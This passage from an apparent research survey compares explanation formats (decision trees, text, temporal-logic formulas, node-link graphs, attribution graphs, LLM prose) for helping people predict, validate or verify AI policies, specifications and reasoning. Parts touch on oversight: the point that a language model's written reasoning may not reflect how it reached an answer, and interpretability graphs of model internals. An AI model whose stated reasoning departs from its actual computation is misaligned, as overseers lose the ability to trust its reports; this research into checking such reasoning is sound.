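In Booth and colleagues' results, by contrast, size clearly affected time and form had little effect. The results may differ because of how much readers had to search. Moving a definition elsewhere or removing the lines of a diagram creates much more searching than rearranging the "ands" and "ors" within one short indented list. On this reading, format matters to the extent that it makes people look for things, as Larkin and Simon argued. None of these experiments directly tests whether that effect grows with the length of a policy.

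### What the experiments left out

Most of this evidence dates from 2011 to 2021. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' newer study compares trees with weights and doesn't repeat the comparison of tables, trees and rules. The advantage Huysmans found for tables therefore still depends on one group of 51 beginners, according to the number Booth and colleagues give.

The explanations were also small. Bin Rawshan's trees had at most eight end points, Piltaver's had 11, and Lage's decision sets had ten lines. By comparison, Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 end points in a tree for a control policy. With six attributes and three tests on a path, a reader never has to combine many conditions. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to much larger trees.

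Researchers often removed harder material before the main experiment and excluded readers who struggled. Slack and colleagues dropped a dataset with ten attributes because people in the pilot study took too long, and Booth and colleagues dropped their two longest forms. Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of the 900 people they recruited, mostly for failing practice questions, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues screened out 300 people and kept 340. These decisions were reasonable because people who don't understand the task produce noise. But if format matters most when readers are close to their limit, the studies removed many of the readers and explanations that would have shown the effect.

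The evidence is also limited because most questions were about a single case. But Huysmans' equivalence task and Piltaver's discovery task required people to look across a whole classifier. The discovery task produced the most errors of Piltaver's four tasks, even though its largest tree had only 11 end points. Someone approving a policy has to do this kind of work on a much larger scale.

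## Can people check a learned policy better from a tree, text or a formula?

When Siu and colleagues asked people to approve or reject everything a specification allowed, format made no detectable difference. In another experiment, people were clearly better at predicting a simulated self-driving car's next moves from a tree than from text. The different tasks probably explain much of the difference in results, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

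### What a specification allows

A *specification* is a set of requirements for how a system may behave. Siu and colleagues wrote theirs in signal temporal logic (STL), the notation for restricting behaviour over time. This formula sets two requirements for the warehouse robot:

```
F[0,30](dock ≤ 1) ∧ G[0,30](person ≥ 2)
```

Here *dock* and *person* are the robot's distances in metres from the dock and from the nearest person, and the intervals are in seconds. In words, the robot has to come within a metre of the dock at some point (F) in the next 30 seconds and stay at least two metres from everyone throughout (G).

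*Video2STL* (2026) describes how to measure a behaviour's *robustness*, the margin by which it meets a formula. Suppose the formula requires the robot to get within 1 metre of the dock and stay at least 2 metres from people. If the robot gets within 0.4 metres of the dock and never comes closer than 2.3 metres to a person, it meets the requirements by 0.6 and 0.3 metres. Its robustness is the smaller number, 0.3, because it has to meet both. A negative number would mean that it had broken a requirement.

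A small change to a formula can alter its meaning a lot, even when the number of symbols and the depth stay the same. The formula F[0,60] G[0,5](dock ≤ 1) requires the robot to reach the dock at some point in the next minute and stay there for five seconds. Swapping the letters gives G[0,60] F[0,5](dock ≤ 1), which requires the robot to reach the dock within five seconds and never leave it for more than five seconds at a time during that minute.

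A policy sets one action for each situation, but a specification usually allows many plans. The robot's two requirements allow any route to the dock, and they also allow the robot to touch the dock and leave without unloading. An operator who wants a delivery should reject this specification, however reliably the robot meets it.

A computer can check whether a plan meets a specification, but not whether the specification matches what the operator wants. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes this point about a robot system that translates ordinary instructions into temporal logic and plans from the result. The plan is guaranteed to be correct only if the translation is, so someone still has to check the translation.

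People can write specifications themselves, translate them from ordinary language, or learn them from examples of good and bad behaviour (*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, 2026). *Video2STL* generates specifications using AI models that process both images and text. Bombara and Belta (2021), in *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees*, use a decision tree method to find a formula that separates two labelled groups of recordings.

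One learned formula that Siu and colleagues quote has the form (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C). This is a small decision tree that tests A, then tests B if A is true or C if it isn't. A is the condition that a quantity *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Putting that condition into words is easy, but it doesn't explain what the system is doing.

Researchers often call such formulas interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim about temporal logic. Three cited social science research to support it, and none tested it on people other than the authors.

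### Judging every plan at once

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses mathematics to specify systems and prove things about them. Each person answered 30 questions drawn at random from a set of 60. A question showed the starting position in a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team. Blue had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding the red agents, which never moved. There were three possible answers:

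- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because some plans that meet it lose.

The specification appeared as an STL formula, as indented English with each condition on its own line, or as a tree with the conditions as its tests. Participants practised with all three formats and got feedback before the main questions.

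They gave the right answer 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone could have done slightly better without reading anything:

| Way of answering | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guess among the three answers | 33% |
| Participants' average | 45% |
| Answer "valid" every time | about 50% |

Neither the format nor the complexity of the specification had a detectable effect on accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods did, but only a weak one (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 people who knew the field well were very confident, and not significantly less confident when they were wrong. That group is too small to rule out a modest difference, but their confidence was clearly a poor guide to whether they were right.

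Unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem, because the English version had none and people did no better with it. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) supports this. It studied students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic (LTL), a related notation in which time passes in steps. They tended to translate formulas into English well, and made many of their mistakes when translating English into formulas.

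Working out what a specification implies seems to be harder than reading its symbols. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students learning Z, another specification language, interpreted 89% of symbols correctly, but only 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations.

### Why people approve bad specifications

Participants tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid. They were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, by 0.82 standard deviations, but wrong more often than right on those that allowed blue to lose, by 1.12 standard deviations. Approving a specification that allows failures is usually more dangerous than rejecting a valid one.

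Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This shortcut gives the right answer for every valid specification but fails whenever a specification allows both wins and losses. A reader who used it on the warehouse formula would picture an ordinary delivery and approve the formula without considering a robot that touches the dock and leaves.

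Offering three answers may have exaggerated the bias. A participant who realised that a specification was invalid could still choose the wrong reason and get no credit, while there was only one way to answer "valid". But Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from Greenman's team, who had asked a yes-or-no question about whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except one, where the sequences broke the formula. Earlier experiments with Z had also found a bias towards approval, so the three answers probably don't fully explain it.

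### What the null result can show

Format may still matter when logic gets hard, even though this experiment found no statistically significant difference. If each format appeared equally often, there were about 620 answers per format. If the answers were also independent, the margin of error on the difference between two formats is about 5.5 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because some specifications were harder than others. The experiment would probably have detected a 15-point advantage, but it could easily have missed a 5-point one.

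Guessing also makes differences in understanding between formats look smaller. Suppose people understand 10% of the specifications in one format and 20% in another, and guess among the three answers for the rest. They would score 40% and 47%, so doubling understanding would raise accuracy by only about seven points, not much more than the margin of error.

Formats can also differ in safety even when their readers are equally accurate overall. In the invented numbers below, both groups score 45%, but readers of the text let through fewer bad specifications.

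| Format | Valid specifications judged correctly | Invalid specifications judged correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Text | 60% | 30% | 45% |

Testing whether format matters less as logic grows more complex requires comparing the effect of format on simple specifications with its effect on complex ones. Siu and colleagues entered format and complexity into their analysis as separate factors, which tests whether format matters on average but doesn't make that comparison. Their sample was also small for the purpose. If they had split the specifications into a simpler half and a more complex half, the margin of error on the change in format's effect would have been about 11 points.

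The range of complexity was also a problem. Even the shortest specification had 17 symbols, and there was only a slight trend towards more errors on the larger ones. Siu and colleagues think stronger influences may have masked the effect of complexity. Cognitive load theory predicts that the effect of format peaks at moderate complexity and then shrinks, so if even the simplest specifications overloaded most readers, format would have made little difference throughout the experiment. Much simpler specifications might then reveal an effect.

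People may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan, rather than being overloaded. If so, simpler specifications wouldn't help much, because readers would still stop too early. The accuracy scores fit both explanations.

The result also applies only to the three formats tested, which all arranged the same written conditions. Readers had to work out what those conditions meant for movement on the grid. A map with the forbidden squares shaded would show some of this directly, so it might help even if trees and indented text don't.

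### Asking readers to draw examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), including Siu, tried to change how people search for flaws. For *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, they recruited 55 adults for a similar game. The blue agent won if it reached its target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. If an agent can move in four directions or stay put, there are 5^30 (about 9 × 10^20) possible sequences of 30 moves before the specification or the edge of the grid rules any out, which is too many for anyone to check one by one.

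The experiment used only one format, so it doesn't compare trees with text. Its specifications kept the structure of STL but replaced the symbols with words such as "always" and "eventually". Hurley and colleagues avoided fuller English because earlier research had found that it leads readers to use everyday shortcuts instead of logic. Those shortcuts may be one reason English didn't help in the earlier experiment.

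Some participants had to draw routes that the specification allowed before they could answer. They needed three winning routes to call it valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. Part of this group got feedback from software that rejected any route that broke the specification. A control group just answered the questions.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
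| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent but didn't significantly improve accuracy. The groups had only 13 to 15 people each after the researchers excluded those who had given up. The data are compatible with a gain of about 16 points from drawing with feedback, or a loss of about six.

Three winning routes can't prove that a specification allows no losing ones. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn routes that it allowed than people who correctly rejected it. So some readers understood the requirements well enough to draw correct examples, but reached the wrong conclusion from them. Others correctly rejected the specification, but because of a losing route that it didn't allow. In this group, 34% of the routes broke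 the specification.

One participant used a better strategy by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and looking for a plan that met every requirement but still failed. Such a plan would show that the specification is invalid.

Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the earlier experiment, but guessing would give 50% here instead of 33% because there were two possible answers instead of three. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it about 30% of the time here and 18% of the time in the earlier experiment. The task was also easier because some plan could always meet the specification. However, the specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols, and had a depth of up to 5.

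Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy this time, so the bias towards approval didn't clearly recur. This may be because participants no longer had to pick the right reason for rejecting a specification. Complexity again had no significant effect. Only 32% of participants correctly answered the hardest question, which contained a "not", but other questions with a "not" were no harder than average.

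### Predicting a self-driving car

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested forward simulation instead of validation. Their 231 online participants watched short clips of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. After each clip, they predicted the car's next set of actions, such as moving right and speeding up, from five options. They answered four questions without an explanation, then repeated the same tasks with one.

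The car's policy came from a collection that Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues built for *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2022) by asking people to fill in trees and describe them in words. The policy was a complete tree with seven tests, three on each path, and eight end points. Each participant saw it in one of four formats: a drawn tree, a paragraph, a simpler indented text, or a program of if-else statements.

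People who saw the tree answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than people who saw the paragraph, and about 1.3 more than people who saw the indented text. This advantage of roughly 30 percentage points is far larger than any effect Siu and colleagues are likely to have missed. The estimates are adjusted for how well people predicted what the car would do before they saw an explanation.

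The researchers also weighted answers by confidence. A right answer earned *c* points and a wrong one lost *c* points, where *c* ran from 0.2 for "not confident" to 1 for "extremely confident". The final score was the total with the explanation minus the total without it. For example, someone who was very confident (0.8) both times, but wrong before the explanation and right after it, gained 1.6 points on that question. Average scores were 2.5 points higher for the tree than for the indented text, and 1.4 points higher for the program than for the text.

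The researchers wrote a simplified, indented version of the text to make it easier to follow, but it didn't improve predictions. Participants still rated it as more useful than the tree or the program. They didn't find the tree hard to use, though. Only the program got significantly lower ratings for ease of use, and one participant without much programming experience called it "functionally useless".

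Programming experience also affected performance. The indented text compared more favorably with the tree and the program among people with little experience. But only 46 participants reported any experience in computer science, or about 12 per format if they were evenly spread, so this finding is less certain than the tree's overall advantage. It suggests that reading trees and programs is partly a learned skill. In an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, one participant who struggled with the tree wanted animated instructions for using it.

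The formats closely matched in content but may not have been identical. The 2024 paper describes the paragraph as the output of a fixed template, while the 2022 paper describes it as one of the collection of texts written by people. A person might have left out a detail that a template would have included. The experiment also used only one small policy, so it can't show whether the tree's advantage would grow or shrink with more logic.

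Explanations can also help people predict what real automated cars will do. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, researchers showed a driver on public roads the concepts behind an automated car's decisions as it made them. This helped the driver anticipate the car's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that any particular format works best.

### When readers give up on the text

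Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) built an interactive diagram called PolicyExplainer and compared it with text in *Why? Why not? When?*. Ten graduate students in computer science used both to find out why a simulated taxi took an action, why it didn't take a different one, and when it would take a given action.

All ten preferred the diagram, and eight gave it the highest possible rating for being easy to understand. The average times in seconds were:

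| Question | Diagram | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | 40 | 98 |
| Why not another action? | 59 | 87 |
| When does it take this action? | 56 | 56 |

These times probably understate how difficult the text was, because participants gave up on many of the text trials. One said the explanations took too much mental effort.

This is weak evidence about format. Participants decided for themselves when they had understood an explanation, and the researchers didn't test whether they were right. The explanations also differed in content. The text listed every condition for an action, but if someone asked when the taxi would take that action, the diagram showed only the three most common cases. People using the diagram could also look at other parts of the display, such as the taxi's route. A text with only the same three cases might have done much better.

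But accuracy scores can miss people who give up. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight such people, four of them from the control group of 17. If a long text makes people stop reading, an experiment that analyses only those who finish will make the text look better than it is. In practice, a reviewer who gives up on a specification may still approve it.

### Does the task explain the conflict?

| Experiment | What people had to judge | Formats | Effect of format on accuracy |
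|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | every plan a specification allows | formula, indented text, tree | none detected |
| Hurley and colleagues | every plan a specification allows | STL with words for operators | not tested |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | a car's next actions in one scene | tree, two texts, program | tree better than both texts |
| Mishra and colleagues | whether they understood an answer | interactive diagram, text | not measured |

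A tree probably helps more with prediction than with validation. To make a prediction for a given driving scene, a reader of the tree can use the scene to answer each test and follow one path, while a reader of the paragraph has to find the sentence that applies.

In capture the flag, readers had no single case to follow, and the tests in the tree covered stretches of time. A reader can only answer a test such as "does the agent stay left of column 5 from step 3 to step 8?" for a particular plan. The tree can help someone check that plan, but it doesn't show which plans to check or when they have checked enough.

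The LTL experiments offer some support, since their participants did better at checking one sequence of events than Siu's did at judging all possible plans. But the LTL participants all had relevant training and chose between two answers instead of three, so the difference in task may not be the only reason they did better.

The other experiments also differ in more than the task. Tambwekar and Gombolay used one small policy about driving, a familiar subject for most people, while Siu and colleagues used dozens of specifications for an unfamiliar game. Format may not affect accuracy even when the task is prediction. Booth and colleagues found no clear effect of logical form on accuracy, though their participants made few mistakes with any form.

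A direct test would present the same policies as trees and as text, in at least three sizes. Some people would predict single cases, and others would approve or reject the whole policy. If the difference in task explains the conflict, the tree should help with prediction at every size, perhaps more as the text gets longer and takes more searching.

The tree should help more with requirements that people can check one branch at a time than with those that depend on many steps, such as whether the robot could ever run out of power.

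## How far do graphs help with plans, long reasoning and networks?

A step in a plan, a chain of reasoning or a neural network can depend on several others and affect several more, whereas only one path leads to each end point in a decision tree. People often draw these structures as *graphs*, with points called nodes joined by connections called edges. A small graph can make the connections obvious, but in one experiment readers usually failed to find the shortest path once a graph had 50 to 100 nodes.

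### What happens to readers as a graph grows?

The usual way to draw a graph is a *node-link diagram*, which shows nodes as dots and edges as lines between them. An *adjacency matrix* is a grid with a row and a column for each node and a mark where the row and column of two connected nodes meet. Both show the same edges, so comparing them tests the effect of format without changing the content.

Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004), in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, compared node-link diagrams with matrices on seven tasks. Fekete's *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs* (2014) lists the tasks as estimating the number of nodes and the number of edges, and finding the best-connected node, a named node, an edge between two nodes, a common neighbour and a path. The graphs had 20, 50 or 100 nodes and three levels of density. The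 largest and densest had 3,600 edges.

Node-link diagrams worked better for small graphs with few edges. Above 20 nodes, people did better with matrices on most tasks. One likely reason is that the lines in a crowded node-link diagram cross each other and run over nodes, while a matrix has no lines. The exception was path finding, where people always did better with node-link diagrams. A matrix makes paths hard to follow because each step takes the reader from a row to a column and then to a new row.

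Size alone doesn't make matrices better, though. In *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*, Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov gave 864 people online 14 tasks on networks of 258 cooking ingredients and 332 airports. On questions about connections, people with node-link diagrams were more accurate than people with matrices in five of ten comparisons and less accurate in three. These networks were larger than Ghoniem's but had only four to six edges per node, compared with 36 in Ghoniem's densest graph.

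The matrix was better for finding common neighbours, since people could scan two rows for columns where both had a mark. It was worse when they had to look far for a label. Accuracy was 79% on a question about the neighbours of a node near the top of the matrix, and 50% on another about a node at the bottom. This fits Larkin and Simon's argument that the distance between related facts matters.

In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for the size at which people can no longer read node-link diagrams reliably. They showed 22 people 42 graphs with 25 to 175 nodes. Each graph had two orange nodes, and people had to count the nodes on the shortest path between them or answer "unsure". The table shows the smallest graphs on which people were wrong or unsure more than half the time.

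| Edges per node | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

With six edges per node and at least 75 nodes, accuracy was about 17%, no better than picking one of the six possible answers at random. Everyone in the experiment had a background in computer science, so the general public would probably do worse. But participants weren't allowed to trace paths with the mouse, and software that highlights a node's connections might help people read larger graphs.

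The number of nodes and the number of edges each accounted for about 70% of the variation in how hard the graphs were. The length of the shortest path alone was a poor predictor. In Piltaver's decision trees, by contrast, the depth of the question mattered more than the size of the tree. A reader can follow one branch of a tree and ignore the rest, but has to compare many routes to find the shortest path through a network.

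The limits in the table therefore don't apply directly to decision graphs, where the result of each test tells the reader which edge to follow. They are more relevant to validation, where a reader has to explore many paths to find out whether any of them leads from a normal situation to a dangerous one.

### Does effort fall when people give up?

Yoghourdjian and colleagues also recorded pupil size, heart rate and electrical activity in the brain. Mental effort tends to widen the pupils and strengthen slow brain waves called theta waves. The researchers combined accuracy, response time and people's difficulty ratings into one score for each graph, then sorted the graphs into five groups from easiest to hardest.

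Pupil size first rose with difficulty and then fell, as did theta activity at seven of nine places on the scalp. The researchers think people stopped trying once the task became very difficult. The response times offer some support for this. With six edges per node, people didn't take longer on larger graphs, apparently because they quickly chose "unsure".

Measured effort fell on the hardest graphs, but the experiment didn't establish that giving up was the cause. The analysis excluded "unsure" answers, so anyone in it who had given up must still have submitted a number. The brain measure covered only the five seconds before each answer, so a person who worked hard for a minute and then guessed might have looked relaxed. The pupil measure is harder to dismiss, because it used the widest point during the whole task. Larger graphs also made the screen slightly darker, which should have widened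 people's pupils rather than narrowed them. Heart-rate variability didn't fall on the hardest graphs, possibly because it also reflects stress.

If people did give up, a low reading could mean either that a graph was easy or that it was too hard to follow, and researchers would have to check accuracy as well to tell which. Giving up would also help explain why a better format can stop making a difference, since people who have stopped looking at a graph can't benefit from its layout.

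### What does a plan's graph show that a list hides?

Suppose the warehouse robot has this plan:

1. Open the dock door by radio.
2. Charge the battery.
3. Collect the parcel from the shelf beside the charger.
4. Take the parcel to the dock.
5. Load the parcel onto the lorry.

The list gives an order but not the reasons for it. A *causal graph* of the plan has an arrow from one step to another if the earlier step makes something true that the later one needs:

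```
Open the door ───────────────────────────┐

├─→ Load the lorry
Charge ─────────┐                        │
                ├─→ Take parcel to dock ─┘
Collect parcel ─┘
```

The graph shows what each step is for. If the charger breaks, the robot can still open the door and collect the parcel, but can't take it to the dock. The graph also shows which parts of the order matter. Charging and collecting can happen in either order, and the robot can open the door at any time before loading. That makes eight workable orders, and the list shows only one of them.

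Arrows of this kind don't show every constraint. If the door closes by itself after five minutes, opening it first may ruin the plan, even though the arrow from "open the door" to "load the lorry" is correct. The designer would have to add the time limit separately.

A written list can express the same links as a graph if it gives the purpose of each step, as in "Charge the battery, so that the robot can reach the dock" and "Open the door, so that the robot can load the lorry." A fair test would compare the graph with this annotated list rather than with a bare list of steps. Readers would answer questions such as which steps would fail if the charger broke, for plans of perhaps 5, 20 and 100 steps.

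No published experiment seems to have compared graphs with other formats for explaining plans. Research on explaining plans has mostly addressed other questions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a study in which people saw a robot's route on a map and judged whether it was valid and as good as possible. They could ask for details missing from their map, and most of them judged the route correctly. This suggests that a plan can be confusing because readers lack a fact, which a new layout wouldn't supply.

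Other studies asked what people like. *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2020) had 120 people choose the best explanation from a clothes-folding robot, with options including simple pictures. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), people compared a plan with alternatives and generally found this useful. One participant wanted the final explanation as a sentence, and another wanted to see what the robots were doing.

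Some planning software combines text and pictures. The tool in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) can replace the formal names of actions with ordinary sentences and add a picture of the starting situation and an animation of the plan. This is sensible for people who don't know the notation, but a study that uses all of these together can't show which one helps.

The closest evidence on how people combine graphs and words comes from causal graphs of data, not plans. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026), 24 people could freely consult a graph of causes and effects, a direct explanation in text, and a story. They used the graph to work out the overall structure, then turned to the text when they were unsure about a particular point. A planner's display could work the same way, showing the reason for an arrow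 when the reader selects it.

### Checking a language model's written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning, and anyone relying on the answer may need to find any wrong steps. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether graphs and other formats make this easier. They analysed the answers of 125 students at two American universities, who each checked ten solutions to school maths problems. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different kind of planted error, such as a wrong unit conversion.

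Each student saw only one format, either ordinary text or one of three interactive versions. The interactive text showed one step at a time. The code-like version turned each step into a line that calculated a value. The graph showed quantities as nodes and the operations connecting them as edges.

| Format | Correctly judged the solution right or wrong | Found the faulty step | Average time per solution |
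|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code-like version | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats beat ordinary text by a statistically significant margin on both measures of accuracy, but no two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues report an identical overall test statistic for all three measures, which is probably a copying error in at least two cases, so the pairwise comparisons are more reliable.

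The students' right-or-wrong judgments are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any group. Finding the faulty step is a better measure of understanding because students can't do it just by assuming that a solution is wrong.

Readers of the graph scored best, but much of the improvement came from features that all the interactive versions shared. These versions put the problem beside the solution, listed the important quantities, gave each variable its own colour, and let students move back and forth through the steps. Interactive text had these features without a graph, and its readers found the faulty step 13 percentage points more often than readers of ordinary text. Readers of the graph did another 6 points better, so about two-thirds of the total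 gain came without any graph. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether those 6 points were statistically significant. The three interactive formats didn't differ significantly in how well readers judged whether solutions were right or wrong.

The graph may still have helped, since with about 31 students per format, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the interactive versions. But the graph version also had explanatory text underneath, so its score reflects both. To isolate the graph's effect, researchers would need to test text and graphs, each with and without the interactive features.

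The experiment also didn't test long reasoning. Every solution had four to seven steps, because Zhou and colleagues worried that longer ones would overburden students. A seven-step graph is far smaller than the networks that were too hard for Yoghourdjian's readers. If a model writes hundreds of steps, a graph of all of them could also be too hard to read.

### Graphs of what happens inside a language model

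Finding no mistakes in the written reasoning doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way. An *attribution graph* is meant to trace the computation itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a graph of neurons would be hard to interpret. The researchers first train a substitute for part of the model, built from millions of *features*. Only a small number of features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or words that start with D.

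They then give the model a prompt and draw a graph of how it chose the next word. The nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs, and the errors where the substitute doesn't match the original. Each edge shows how much one node directly contributes to another. The contribution is *a* × *w*, where *a* is how active the source node is and *w* is the strength of the connection. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 1.5 to that feature. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

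*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In a simplified graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which leads to "Austin". The full graph is much messier, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

Ameisen and colleagues make the graph smaller by *pruning* it, keeping only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Their default settings typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. The table shows how the graph for one prompt changes as pruning gets heavier. *Completeness* measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

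| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 27 makes it much easier to take in but reduces its completeness by a third. Unlike redrawing a rule list as a tree, pruning removes part of the explanation.

Even after pruning, graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, according to Ameisen and colleagues. A graph with 300 nodes and 30,000 edges would have 100 edges per node, compared with at most six in Yoghourdjian's experiment. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies a similar method to a model that generates images. Its pruned graphs had a median of 310 or 493 nodes, depending on the type of feature, which the paper calls a "small interpretable size". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), however, states that most attribution graphs still have too many nodes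 for people to interpret by hand.

Ameisen and colleagues built a viewer in which researchers can select a node in such a graph, see its connections and follow one path at a time, so they don't have to read the whole graph at once. This makes the task more like reading a worked example, although readers still have to decide which path to follow.

### How grouping turns features into concepts

Researchers also combine related features into *supernodes*, which work like chunks in human memory. In one of Ameisen's examples, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers put the three features in one box.

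Grouping a whole graph by hand can take one or two hours, and Ameisen and colleagues say it probably loses information. Several teams have tried to automate the grouping. *ADAG* (2026) groups features and describes each group in ordinary language. Patel and colleagues asked a language model to group features using their descriptions. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. But on arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show how the model being studied did the calculation.

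That weakness matters because the details can be surprising. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some paths in its graph estimate the size of the total and another works out the last digit. Together they give 95. A single box labelled "addition" would be accurate but would hide these separate paths.

### What the graphs leave out

Even before pruning, attribution graphs omit parts of the computation. A language model uses a mechanism called *attention* to select which earlier words to draw information from, and the graph doesn't explain how they are selected. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had marked B as the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as the correct answer. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in cases like this.

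Errors in the substitute can also hide the explanation. In one test, someone used deliberately garbled text to ask for malicious software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the garbled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, although it can matter that a feature is inactive. The researchers found "can't answer" features that the model suppresses when it recognises a name. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone it doesn't know, a reader would have to see why those features were inactive.

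Finally, each graph covers one prompt, so it is closer to explaining a single decision than the model's general policy. A reader who understands the graph perfectly may still not know what the model will do with a different prompt.

### Has anyone tested how well people understand them?

No published experiments seem to measure how well people understand attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues instead changed features inside the model and checked whether the effects matched the graph. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. This is evidence that the graph reflects something true about the model, but readers may still find an accurate graph confusing.

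Patel and colleagues used another language model to judge how interpretable their groups were. In one test, the model read the description of a group and tried to pick which of ten features belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for groups made by people and 81% for automatic groups of similar size, compared with 10% for guessing. The descriptions are therefore informative to a language model, but these scores don't measure whether a person could follow the whole graph or notice that something was missing.

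Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs and a public website for exploring them. Other researchers could use these tools to show some readers a graph and others the same groups and connections in prose, then ask them all what would happen if someone suppressed one group. They could easily check the answers by suppressing that group in the model.

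Ameisen's arithmetic example would make a good question. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. A reader who understood the graph could predict that only the last digit would change. Predicting the 8 would be harder. The model seems to have added 9 to itself, but when the researchers suppressed the features for the 9 instead, it answered 91, not the 92 it would have reached by adding 6 to itself.

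## Do readers prefer the format that helps them?

A language model can turn a rule list, a decision tree or an attribution graph into a few paragraphs of prose within seconds, and readers often like the result. In one experiment, prose also helped them understand an AI's decisions better, but in others it made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

### What prose can add and what it can hide

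Prose can put a decision in terms the reader already uses. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, give the example of software that recommends changing a patient's dose. A typical technical explanation lists scores, such as age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15, but a nurse needs to know why the change makes medical sense for this patient. A language model can explain that in ordinary words, adapt the wording to the nurse's training and answer questions. They base their argument on theory and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, and didn't test whether such explanations improve decisions.

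Prose can also emphasise what matters. A decision tree usually draws every test in the same size box, but a writer can begin with "Above all, the robot stops for people." If the reader wants to know whether the robot would put off a delivery to recharge, a language model can answer that question, so the reader doesn't have to find the right branch.

The same freedom makes it easy to leave the logic ambiguous. Suppose a language model describes the warehouse robot like this: "The robot stops for people and otherwise gets on with its deliveries, recharging when it needs to." The sentence is true, but a reader can't tell whether a loaded robot with a low battery charges first or delivers first. A tree would show the order. Follow-up questions help only readers who notice that something is missing.

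Fluent text can also contain plain errors. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write short stories about individual predictions, using SHAP values, which score how much each attribute pushed a prediction up or down. In one printed example, a rejected loan applicant lives "in their own house", but according to the data above the story, the applicant rents.

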